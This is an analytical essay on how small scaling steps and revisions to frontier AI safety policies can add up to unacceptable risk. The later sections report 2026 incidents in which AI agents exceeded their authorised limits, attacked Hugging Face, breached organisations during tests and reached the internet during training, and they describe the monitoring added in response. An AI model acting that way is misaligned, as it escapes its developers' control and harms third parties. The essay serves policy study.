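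With imperfect tests, it can pay to test several times within one zone. Let m be the chance that a test misses the danger. Adding an nth test for each zone helps only if the first n − 1 tests have missed and this one doesn't, so it is worthwhile as long as

c < H × (w/10) × m^(n−1) × (1 − m)

The next table uses this rule with w = 2 and 60% detection. For the shared blind spot, it uses the earlier assumption that a quarter of dangers are invisible.

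| Harm compared with cost of a test | Best step, independent errors | Warning missed | Best step, shared blind spot | Warning missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times | 2 | 40% | 2 | 40% |
| 100 times | 0.67 | 6% | 1 | 28% |
| 1,000 times | 0.33 | 0.4% | 0.67 | 26% |
| 10,000 times | 0.25 | 0.07% | 0.4 | 25% |

The best step shrinks slowly as the stakes rise. If test errors are independent, a tenfold increase in harm justifies only two or three more tests per zone. If the tests share a blind spot, the best steps are larger than with independent errors, because repeating the same test stops being useful sooner. These larger steps are not necessarily safe. A developer facing a 25% chance of missing the warning, and a harm 10,000 times the cost of a test, should probably pay for a different kind of test or stop at a lower level.

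### Using the time between steps

A pause can also give researchers time to make the next level safer, which the threshold model leaves out. Gan's paper estimates how long this might take. It considers the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. A regulator wants to cap the monthly risk without delaying any milestone by more than 12 months, because a rival might catch up during a longer delay.

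Without protection, the last model in this scenario is about 57 times as risky as the cap allows. If the laboratory puts all of its computing power into safety research, it can halve the risk every 2.9 months, so it needs about 17 months to get below the cap.

Gan's solution is to do safety research first and then develop at the original speed. This is feasible because the laboratory's computing power doubles every six months. If it starts a year late, it can follow the same path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, leaving the rest for safety research. Even if that research is barely productive enough for the plan to work, the risk of catastrophe falls to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

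These figures rest on judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can meet both the cap and the deadline. A late pause also can't undo an earlier dangerous step.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, ask how a regulator should control the pace of a technology when it knows less than the company developing it. People learn about a technology by scaling it up and by waiting, and some side effects appear only after enough of both. They recommend that the regulator cap how far the technology may advance in each period and revise the cap as evidence arrives. They prove that this rule gives society the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what the company is learning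 or how far the company's interests differ from everyone else's. It is also the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would not later have reason to replace.

A company should be free to go more slowly than the cap, since waiting preserves the option of stopping if bad news arrives. The main model, though, assumes the technology is either beneficial or harmful throughout, so it cannot be used to work out where a threshold lies or how large a step should be.

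Gradual growth can be best even without a regulator if each step gives noisy evidence about the value of the whole project. In Diekert's reservoir, an expansion reveals only that one more level is safe. Ekström, Kitapbayev and colleagues (2024), in *An irreversible investment problem with a learning-by-doing feature*, study an investor who learns a project's value faster by investing more, and find that under some conditions the investor should expand gradually.

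### More than one actor

When several users share the reservoir, each keeps the extra water it draws but shares the risk with everyone. Suppose each user gets a benefit equal to its own use, and all lose everything if their total use crosses the threshold. Under the uniform belief, a single user takes 5 units. Two users who choose separately take 6.7 in total, and five take 8.3. The chance that the reservoir survives falls from 50% to 33% and then to 17%.

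This one-period example leaves out a benefit that Diekert includes. When an expansion turns out to be safe, everyone can use the higher level from then on. This partly offsets the private incentive to take risks, but experiments are still too large in most cases. If the present level is valuable enough, the users can all decide to stay there. If it is not, they may still avoid emptying the reservoir, but they expand further than is best for the group. If the expansion proves safe, their best choice is then to stay at the new level.

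In *Racing to Ruin*, by contrast, only the highest level matters. If each of the two firms can see immediately whether the other has stopped, they advance at least as far as a monopolist would, but no further than the point where neither would want to advance alone. If they learn of a stop too slowly, both may continue until a disaster occurs.

Competition makes developers less likely to act on warnings. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a winner-takes-all race to AGI in which a disaster harms the leader and the follower equally, so the harm cancels out when a developer compares leading with following. A limited disaster could therefore convince everyone that the stakes are higher without slowing anyone down, unless it led governments to impose liability or otherwise change what developers stand to gain. If a developer heeds only half of its warnings, four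 independent tests in the warning zone fail to stop it 24% of the time, compared with 2.6% if it heeds all of them.

### Drug trials and safe exploration

Researchers who test a new cancer drug on people for the first time also approach a threshold of unknown position, the highest dose that patients can tolerate. In the traditional "3+3" design, they give a low dose to three patients. If none has a severe reaction, the next three get a higher dose. If one does, three more patients get the same dose, and the researchers raise it only if none of those three has a severe reaction. They stop raising the dose once two patients have severe reactions at the same dose.

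This is a fairly weak test of any one dose. If a dose causes severe reactions in 10% of patients, the trial moves on to a higher one 91% of the time. At a rate of 30% it does so 49% of the time, and at 50%, 17% of the time. The design works because reactions usually become more common as the dose rises, so a danger researchers miss at one dose is likely to show up at the next. They find the limit by going slightly past it, which harms a few patients.

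Nobody can find a catastrophic AI threshold the way a drug trial finds a dangerous dose. Harm to one patient in a trial does not spread to the others, whereas an AI system that escaped control could affect everyone. A higher dose is also more of the same drug, while a new AI model may differ from its predecessor in ways that matter more than size. Finally, an AI model might have reason to hide signs of danger, while patients have no reason to hide their reactions.

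Even drug trials have gone wrong when the steps came too quickly. In March 2006, researchers in London gave an experimental antibody called TGN1412 to six healthy volunteers, about ten minutes apart. The dose was small by the usual standard, a 500th of one that had seemed safe in monkeys, but all six had received it before the first fell ill. All six survived but needed intensive care. A British expert group later recommended leaving enough time between the first people given such a drug to observe its effects.

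Under stronger assumptions, some algorithms can avoid crossing the threshold at all. SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui, Alkis Gotovos, Joel Burdick and Andreas Krause introduced in 2015, starts from settings known to be safe and measures how far each is from violating a safety limit. If this margin is M and can shrink by at most L per unit of change in the settings, any step smaller than M/L is safe. Because measurements contain errors, the algorithm uses a cautious estimate of M. Researchers have tuned drones' flight controls this way.

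For example, suppose the threshold is at 6 and the margin shrinks by 1 per unit. The user doesn't know this and sets L at 2 to be safe. At level 0 the margin is 6, so the first step can be almost 3. That leaves a margin of about 3, which allows a step of 1.5, then one of 0.75. The steps keep getting smaller and never cross the threshold. But if the user wrongly sets L at 0.5, the algorithm allows a first step of 12, which would cross it.

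To use SafeOpt, an AI developer would need a continuous measure of how close its model is to causing a catastrophe, and a reliable limit, L, on how fast that measure can change. Tests of cyberattack skills are one of the better candidates for such a measure, and in spring 2026 those skills improved much faster than expected from two successive trends. If the danger begins abruptly, with no measurable change beforehand, no value of L is high enough, and SafeOpt would never leave level 0.

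## How small acceptable steps can add up to an unacceptable risk

A developer that waited for proof of safety would never take a step, so in practice it accepts a small risk each time. Suppose each new model carries a 1% risk of catastrophe. The chance that thirty models all avoid catastrophe is 0.99^30, or about 74%, so the total risk is about 26%, although the developer never agreed to that much risk in any single decision. This is *incremental creep*, the build-up of an unacceptable total risk from steps each judged acceptable.

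The calculation assumes that each step still carries a 1% risk after every earlier model has turned out safe. But the risk at every step might come from the same doubt, such as whether the developer's whole approach to training is sound, and each safe step would then reduce that doubt. This doesn't lower the total by much. If the risk is equally likely to be zero at every step or 2% at every step, the total over thirty steps is still 23%.

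A series of small risks can be worth taking if the benefits add up too, but someone has to track the total risk. If each step carries a 1% risk, a society willing to accept a total risk of 10% will nearly reach that limit after ten steps. Five developers taking one step each per round would get there in two rounds. Keeping the total below 1% over thirty steps would require a risk of about 1 in 3,000 per step.

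The total risk also depends on whether each step makes the next one safer or more dangerous. In the table, the first step always carries a 1% risk.

| Risk of each step compared with the last | Risk of the 30th step | Total risk after 30 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% lower | 0.05% | 9% |
| The same | 1% | 26% |
| 10% higher | 16% | 82% |

Nobody could measure the difference between a 1% risk and a 1.1% risk, so a developer that compared each model only with the one before it could follow the bottom row while believing it was following the middle row.

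### Fresh mistakes and shared learning

With several developers, each round of decisions gives the most optimistic one another chance to be wrong. In the earlier case, five developers all want the best level, x*, and their estimates of it have independent errors of typical size σ. In one round, the highest estimate exceeds x* by 1.16σ on average. If they choose ten times and the level can rise but never fall, later rounds can increase an overshoot but cannot correct it.

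If the developers' errors never change, the same developer makes the same highest choice in every round, and the expected overshoot stays at 1.16σ. But if the errors are independent from round to round, for example because the developers have new tests or new managers, the final level is the highest of 50 estimates and the expected overshoot is 2.25σ.

The developers do much better if they gather evidence before they act. Suppose each makes four independent assessments while the level is still below x*, then chooses their average. Averaging halves the typical error, so the expected overshoot falls to 0.58σ and the expected loss to a quarter of its one-round value. If the five developers also shared their assessments, they would all choose the average of all twenty, and the expected overshoot would be zero.

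| Assessments per developer | Expected overshoot if developers act on each one | Expected overshoot if each developer averages its own first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.16σ | 1.16σ |
| 2 | 1.54σ | 0.82σ |
| 4 | 1.87σ | 0.58σ |
| 10 | 2.25σ | 0.37σ |

This is an illustration, and real errors are partly permanent and partly new in each round. If the variance of each error is split equally between the two parts, the overshoot after ten rounds is about 2.0σ, which is most of the way to the worst case.

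The illustration suggests that increments ease the unilateralist's curse if they keep the level below x* while developers collect and combine independent evidence, but worsen it if each increment gives somebody another chance to act on a new mistake that nobody can reverse. If a company can withdraw what it has released, a later decision can replace an earlier one, and the overshoot need not build up.

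Pooling evidence may be difficult because the same evidence can help rivals go faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other companies how to go faster. Developers could still share their estimates of how dangerous a level is without sharing the methods for reaching it, though other companies would then have to take those estimates partly on trust.

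### The self-torturer

In the illustration, every developer aims at a fixed level. People who take many small steps may instead compare each step with the last. The philosopher Warren Quinn described where this can lead in *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (1990). A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Starting at 0, he may turn it up by one setting each week and receive $10,000, but he can never turn it down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so taking the money always looks like the better choice. Yet the highest settings are so painful that he would gladly give back all the money to return to 0.

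Suppose the pain at setting n is as bad as losing $20 × n². His best stopping point is then 250, where he has $2.5 million and pain as bad as losing $1.25 million. At 500 the pain cancels out the money, and at 1,000 he is $10 million worse off than when he started. But moving from 250 to 251 leaves him only $20 worse off, so he probably won't notice that he has passed the best setting.

Quinn thought the man should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it, even though one more setting will look attractive when he gets there. Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy replied in 1997 that Quinn was wrong to treat neighbouring settings as equally painful. They argued that a difference too small to notice in one comparison can still be real on average, and that at some setting the extra pain is no longer worth $10,000. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman (2012) accept that no single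 turn of the dial ruins the man's life. They compare his aim of avoiding severe pain to other vague projects, which a person can fail at through many choices that are each harmless. He has to stop somewhere, although no setting is the only correct place to stop.

All three replies count against the excuse that one more step makes no difference. They also suggest that a somewhat arbitrary limit can be better than none. But the self-torturer can try the settings before he commits, so he knows how bad they are. AI developers have to set a limit before they know what lies beyond it, and they may later learn something that justifies moving it.

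A developer can also judge its next step against a rival's model instead of its own previous setting. If two companies take turns releasing models, and each accepts up to 10% more risk than the other's latest model carries, the risk can grow 17-fold in thirty releases. Each company could truthfully say that the *marginal risk* of each of its models, the risk it adds to what already exists, was small.

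A fixed baseline prevents small increases in risk from adding up unnoticed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) compares the help a model gives would-be weapon makers with the help available from online resources in 2023, to measure how much risk current models create. The July 2026 version also uses a world with only the AI models of 2023 as its baseline for novel chemical and biological weapons. If it used the latest competing model instead, a dangerous capability would no longer count as added risk once two companies had it.

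### Accepted damage before the Challenger launch

The sociologist Diane Vaughan documented a case of shifting comparisons in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the space shuttle's booster rockets, and engineers had designed the joints on the assumption that hot gas would not damage the rings. After the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one. They calculated how much rubber a ring could lose and still seal the joint, decided there was a safety margin, and continued flying.

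When the damage recurred, engineers could treat it as something they had already analysed. Later flights brought more serious damage, and they found reasons to accept that too. The analysis behind each acceptance became part of the case for the next. Vaughan called this process the *normalisation of deviance*, in which a group comes to treat as normal what it once considered a fault under its own standards. Staff mostly followed NASA's procedures, and she rejected the view that managers had knowingly broken the rules and gambled with the crew's lives.

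The evening before Challenger's last launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer advised against flying in such cold weather. They couldn't prove the seals would fail, and managers overruled them. On 28 January 1986, a joint failed and all seven people on board died.

The shuttle had flown safely 24 times by then, but this was much weaker evidence of safety than it may have seemed. If the risk of losing a shuttle were 4% per flight, there would still be a 38% chance of 24 safe flights in a row. At a risk of 1%, the chance would be 79%. So 24 safe flights aren't enough to distinguish between the two risks with any confidence.

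NASA had at least written down what its design was supposed to do, so Vaughan could compare later decisions with the original standard. AI companies' safety policies allow a similar comparison if the old versions remain available.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

According to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*, Chris Painter of METR liked the emphasis on transparency in Anthropic's February 2026 policy but feared that the policy's flexibility could have a "frog-boiling" effect.

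One test of the charge is the threshold at which AI's contribution to AI research calls for stronger precautions. Anthropic had two tiers for this in May 2025 and one in July 2026.

| Policy | Capability that meets the threshold | What Anthropic said it would do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2025, lower tier | Fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | Protect the model against theft by non-state attackers, and make a documented case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to acceptable levels |
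| May 2025, higher tier | Achieving or projecting two years of average 2018–2024 progress in one year | Protect the model against theft by states at a minimum, and probably make a similar case |
| July 2026 | Replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or doubling the pace of AI progress | Carry out ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical development work, test alignment systematically and publish externally reviewed risk reports |

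The doubling in Anthropic's 2026 policy closely resembles the higher tier of its 2025 policy, so Anthropic raised the bar much less than it appears from comparing one entry-level researcher with the entire research staff. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe the February 2026 version as replacing two thresholds with one at the old higher tier. Anthropic dropped the lower tier, along with the promise to make a documented safety case on reaching it. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place, and that its new risk reports may contain some of the same analysis.

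Losing the lower tier still matters because an earlier warning leaves more time to prepare. Anthropic says in its 2026 policy that it may be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with less demanding precautions.

The baseline for the doubling also changed. In 2025 Anthropic used the average pace from 2018 to 2024, which it estimated as a 35-fold increase in effective compute each year. Doubling that pace would fit two years of progress into one, an increase of roughly 1,000 times. The 2026 policy instead uses both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions and the fastest extended pace it has seen without them. This baseline can be higher than the old average, but it should not rise as AI takes over more of the research. That is an important protection against creep, because if the pace rose by 20% every year and Anthropic compared each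 year only with the last, it would never see a doubling, even though the pace would have doubled after four years.

In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold isn't met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if AI makes it far faster than it would otherwise be. The threshold is meant to detect the start of *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing pace. Anthropic reasons that when progress is steady or slowing, other factors might continue to offset AI's contribution, so there would be no reason to expect a runaway acceleration. That reasoning is coherent, but the revised threshold could miss the danger that people might struggle to understand and control research done almost entirely by AI, even if progress stayed steady.

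### Drift or correction

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the February rewrite besides competition. Fixed capability levels had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests didn't establish that the risk was high. Longer studies remained ambiguous, partly because stronger models were available by the time the studies finished. The company also thought it might be impossible to achieve the safeguards for higher levels by itself. It cited a report in which RAND, a research organisation, says that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible".

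Ambiguous tests are a reason to correct a threshold, but the difficulty of implementing a safeguard is a weaker reason to drop it, because the difficulty doesn't reduce the danger. Williams and Freund mention the further argument that a demanding safeguard gives a company an incentive not to admit that it has reached the threshold, so a less demanding policy might produce more honest reports. They think it better to acknowledge such constraints than to retain promises that a company won't fulfill, but worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks and gives other companies an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

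One revision isn't enough to tell whether a policy is drifting, so the table lists some of the main changes since October 2024. Most of them come from the changelog of the July 2026 version.

| Update | Removed or loosened | Added or tightened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | A fixed sixfold safety buffer in tests | A threshold for AI research |
| March 2025 | A promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance | A higher weapons threshold, and two tiers for AI research |
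| May 2025 | Sophisticated insiders among the attackers its security standard had to stop | |
| February 2026 | The pause pledge and the lower AI research tier | Regular risk reports and a public safety roadmap |
| April 2026 | | Power for its oversight trust to request external reviews |
| July 2026 | Full risk reports for all regular-clearance staff (now at least 200 employees) | Disclosure of every redaction in public risk reports |

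Anthropic explained most of these changes when it made them, and some of the explanations are good. For example, it dropped the sixfold buffer because it didn't think the science of testing could support such a precise number. It described another set of revisions in April 2026, including changes to the research threshold, as mostly clarifications. But nearly everything it added in 2026 concerns reporting and review, while the most important things it removed were limits on what the company could do. Someone who compared each version only with the previous one could miss that shift.

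The threshold has remained reachable. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026) reports that Anthropic declared in a stock market filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The system card for Mythos 5.2, dated the previous day, says that the model has not met the threshold. A company trying to postpone its obligations would probably not have declared the threshold met based on a forecast.

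It may still have been late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's models was low on 15 July but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not yet been crossed. METR later estimated the pace at 1.9 times that before October 2025, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, nevertheless thought that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already.

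Anthropic revised the threshold on 8 July, a week before the date METR examined. The revision is unlikely to have affected the result, although its timing might look suspicious. It excluded cases in which the pace stays steady or slows, whereas METR found that the pace had risen sharply. Anthropic's difficulty in noticing an acceleration is more worrying. In its October filing, Anthropic warned that it might not identify one until afterwards, and Zinner found that a week later the company added that this had already happened.

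The charge of drift is stronger when applied to the consequences of meeting the threshold. At the higher tier, the 2025 policy required protection against theft by states. The 2026 policy only recommends such protection for the whole industry. A footnote in the older policy did let Anthropic lower the requirement if a rival reached a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Still, in November 2026 Anthropic could declare that it had met the threshold while it was "evaluating the implications".

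If Anthropic were drifting, its choices should mostly go in one direction, and they don't. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes a dispute about this between Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, and Dario Amodei, its chief executive. Calvin's examples of drift include the abandoned commitment to stop, heavy spending on faster AI research and a separate compliance framework with no binding rules on internal use. Amodei replied by citing costly choices in the other direction, including strict biology filters and a delay to Mythos.

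Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic chose to delay training by six weeks to meet higher security and safety standards first, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. A company can become more careful in particular decisions while committing less firmly to caution in future ones. The thresholds look more like an attempted correction, but the obligations attached to them are weaker, which looks more like drift.

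### What gradual release builds

Supporters of gradual release can point to the top row of the first table, where each step makes the next one safer and the total risk stays below 10%, however many steps there are. A single large step would expose society to the final level before anyone had practised defending against it. Amodei (2026) similarly argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk depends on the safeguards developers build and on how AI itself helps with defence.

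An early example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI published in four sizes between February and November 2019. OpenAI used those months to study misuse with outside researchers, and released a detector that recognised about 95% of the largest model's text. GPT-2 was far too weak to cause a catastrophe, but publishing the largest version in February would have left no time for this work before its release.

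More recent evidence comes from Anthropic, whose policy led it to develop filters that block dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says it activated its stronger safeguards in May 2025 and has been improving them since. In February 2026 it set a further goal of finding ways around these filters at least as well as the hundreds of people in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system that the company compared with bounties run between April and September, and records the goal as completed in October, almost three months early. Anthropic assessed its own work, but it could compare the system's results with those of people attacking real models.

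AI models can also strengthen defences directly. Mathur reports that Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, which Amodei considered typical of what AI-driven searches were finding across the industry. If existing models can find weaknesses before stronger models or their users exploit them, one step reduces the risk of the next. But the same ability helps attackers, so the benefit depends on defenders using it first.

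None of this evidence establishes that the defences were sufficient, or that they grew faster than the danger. Defences have to be ready before the next level arrives, and Anthropic's experience with its biology studies suggests they may not be. If progress becomes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to prepare for the same increase in capability.

Outsiders also learn little from gradual release if development has moved far ahead of it. Much of the acceleration that METR found came from unreleased models. The Indian Express lists three that finished training between July and October 2026, and METR published its account of them only in November. According to InfoCity's *Anthropic поставил на паузу обучение новой модели Claude* (2026), Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model before using it to speed up further development. That gives the company time to run its own tests,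 but it doesn't help the public build defences against a model it doesn't know exists.

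## Step rules in developers' policies and the warnings of 2026

Between 2023 and 2025, the largest AI developers had rules for how much a model could grow before they tested it again, usually stated as a multiple of effective compute. By the end of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI relied instead on reporting dates and on reviews before a model moved into wider use. In a series of incidents that year, AI agents did things their developers had not authorised. These incidents give some idea of how quickly developers notice warnings and how far they change course.

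### Anthropic's rules

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required a full round of tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute or every three months. In October 2024, the company lengthened the interval to six months. Anthropic explains in its changelog that the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent tests over more thorough ones and better methods.

The May 2025 version kept both triggers. A model needed full testing if it was "notably more capable" than the last fully tested one, meaning it had either four times the effective compute or six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements made after pretraining. Anthropic counted these improvements in calendar time because it had no way to measure them more precisely. It aimed to finish the tests and reach a decision within about a month. A footnote also allowed its Responsible Scaling Officer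 to choose a step smaller than fourfold if a model was just below a danger threshold and the next safeguards weren't ready. Smaller steps are sensible in that case if the threshold's position is roughly known, but the footnote did not require them.

In October 2024, Anthropic dropped its sixfold buffer, a margin between current models and a dangerous capability. Because the buffer was wider than the fourfold step between rounds of tests, at least one round would fall inside it, provided that Anthropic had judged its position correctly. The company replaced the buffer with informal forecasts of how a model would perform by the next round, keeping the fourfold step but no fixed margin of safety.

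Version 3.4, of July 2026, has no compute multiple at all. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, describing its models as they stood up to 30 days earlier. Between reports it must publish a separate analysis in two cases:

- It releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public.
- It determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misaligned goals or automated research than any it has analysed. It then has 30 days.

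The policy does not define "significantly" numerically. These rules also set deadlines for publishing an analysis, while the old ones set deadlines for testing. Anthropic still tests the models it releases and describes the results in system cards, but the timing rules do not require a training run to pause for testing when it reaches a certain size.

Suppose Anthropic starts using a new model internally the day after a report's cut-off date. That report may appear 30 days later and the next one six months after that, so the regular reports might not cover the model for seven months. If Anthropic decides sooner that the model is significantly riskier, the 30-day rule applies. The next report must also consider whether such decisions still look reasonable, but by then the company may have been using the model for months.

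### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, published in December 2023, used smaller steps. The forum post *OpenAI preparedness framework* summarises the rule as testing for dangerous capabilities at least once per twofold increase in effective compute. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* argues that this could be wiser than Anthropic's fourfold rule. It cites research in which in-context learning, the ability to learn a task from a prompt, fully emerged over a fivefold increase in compute. A change in risk could therefore plausibly happen over a threefold increase or less.

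The earlier formula for missing a warning zone also works for multiplicative steps if the step and the zone are measured in logarithms. If the signs of danger appear over a threefold increase, fourfold steps skip the whole zone 21% of the time (1 − ln 3/ln 4), while twofold steps never do. If the signs appear over a fivefold increase, neither step size skips the zone, but twofold steps allow at least two rounds of tests within it, while fourfold steps may allow only one.

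Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework*, of May 2024, aimed to test models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Testing only at sixfold steps would miss a threefold warning zone 39% of the time, though the three-month rule would often call for a test sooner. DeepMind also uses alert thresholds. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes DeepMind's rule that when a model reaches an alert threshold, bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review and approve a response plan. Like Anthropic's old buffer, an alert threshold has to be far enough below the dangerous level of capability to allow for progress before the next test.

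OpenAI's later rules depend more on what a model can do and where people use it. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a system with High capability needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one with Critical capability also needs them during development. By then developers often updated their models without fully retraining them. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI therefore wanted automated tests that could keep up with these updates, supplemented by deeper reviews.

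In 2026 OpenAI added checks between stages. OpenAI's *AI policy window* describes a mandatory alignment evaluation before broader internal use of Astra. By November the company required a safety review before any model moved from research to internal deployment, or from there to customers. But a training run can add much capability while a model is still in the research stage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is similarly limited because its risk process covers models deployed to outsiders and only some internal uses.

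METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that developers typically schedule tests during training and before and after deployment. The tests during training matter most for the size of a step, and the fixed multiples for these tests have largely disappeared.

### How long a fourfold step takes

Suppose the training compute of the largest models grows fivefold a year and better algorithms make each unit of compute three times as effective. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year, and the time it takes to grow by a factor of K is

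12 × ln K / ln 15 months

Under these assumptions, a fourfold increase takes 6.1 months, so Anthropic's two triggers from 2024 and 2025 would have been met at about the same time.

The efficiency figure is quite uncertain. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That range corresponds to a yearly efficiency gain of between 1.8 and 5.3 times.

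| Yearly gain in efficiency | Yearly growth in effective compute | Twofold step | Fourfold step | Sixfold step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.8 times | 9 times | 3.8 months | 7.6 months | 9.8 months |
| 3 times | 15 times | 3.1 months | 6.1 months | 7.9 months |
| 5.3 times | 26.5 times | 2.5 months | 5.1 months | 6.6 months |

Even across this wide range, the fourfold interval varies by only two and a half months, because compute is also growing quickly. Anthropic's own estimate of past growth, 35-fold a year, would give an interval of 4.7 months.

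Whether progress is speeding up makes a bigger difference. If effective compute had been growing 15-fold a year and that pace rose by a factor of 1.9, which is METR's estimate for Anthropic, a fourfold step would take 3.2 months and six months would cover a 13-fold increase. This conversion is rough because METR did not measure effective compute directly. But when progress accelerates, a rule based on a multiple automatically brings tests closer together, unlike a calendar rule. Anthropic can report every three months instead of every six, and it has the off-cycle analyses, but both leave the timing partly to its own judgement.

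All of these multiples would have been poor measures of what went wrong in 2026. Most of the incidents involved agents that worked for long periods with tools, an ability that depends a lot on reinforcement learning and on the freedom developers give their models.

### The incidents and pauses of 2026

| Event | When it happened | When somebody noticed | What the developer did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
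| A long-running OpenAI model exceeded its limits in internal use | Before July, exact dates not published | During monitored use | Paused access, added tests and monitoring, restored limited access |
| Agents' access to a Medicare portal | June | Made public by late September at the latest | Joined a wider review of agents' activity |
| OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to its agents on 20 July | Stopped risky workloads, then paused some training for two weeks |
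| Anthropic models breached three organisations during tests | From April | Disclosed on 30 July | Paused some tests and higher-risk training |
| An OpenAI model in training reached the internet | 20 September | Within 15 minutes | Stopped training its most capable models for 11 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra did worse on alignment tests | Before its planned October release | In internal testing | Cancelled the release |

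The Medicare row is the least certain, and two of its entries are assumptions. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI disclosed in late September that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer. The Medicare access may not have been among those cases, and OpenAI's wider review may not have covered it either. If OpenAI learned of the access only in late September, it had released two flagship models in the meantime, GPT-5.6 Sol in July and GPT-6 Astra in early September, but only one if it found out in August.

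The first event in the table involved a model that OpenAI had designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says that the company's existing tests had missed the model's unwanted behaviour. In one case the model posted a result on a public site despite instructions to report it only inside the company. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but six later record-setting entries in a public contest cited it, including one from Anthropic's Opus 4.7. The unauthorised post had given a rival's model a useful method that OpenAI could not take back.

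OpenAI turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions better, and added a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions. When it replayed earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour and missed only incidents the company judged minor. OpenAI described this work on 20 July and reported no serious circumvention since restoring access several weeks earlier. On the same day, it found that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face.

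The attack took place in a different setting, a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI acknowledged in August that its monitoring had focused on internal deployments and frontier training runs, and had not covered every run in which models used tools. It had learned from the first incident but had not extended the safeguards everywhere something similar could happen.

After the attack, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from working in research clusters on tasks that let them run code or use internet-connected tools. It then reviewed the workloads one by one. It made monitoring compulsory for all training and evaluation that involves tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it covers. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a top-priority alert.

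Anthropic's incidents took longer to become public. The earliest occurred in April, and the company disclosed them on 30 July. In between, it released Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Opus 5, and it may have known about the breaches when it released at least one of these models. Anthropic said in August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

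OpenAI noticed the September incident much faster. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, its monitoring flagged the model's internet access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI had teams of agents attack its research systems during the pause and fixed the weaknesses they found. Training resumed on 1 October, but the company announced this only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

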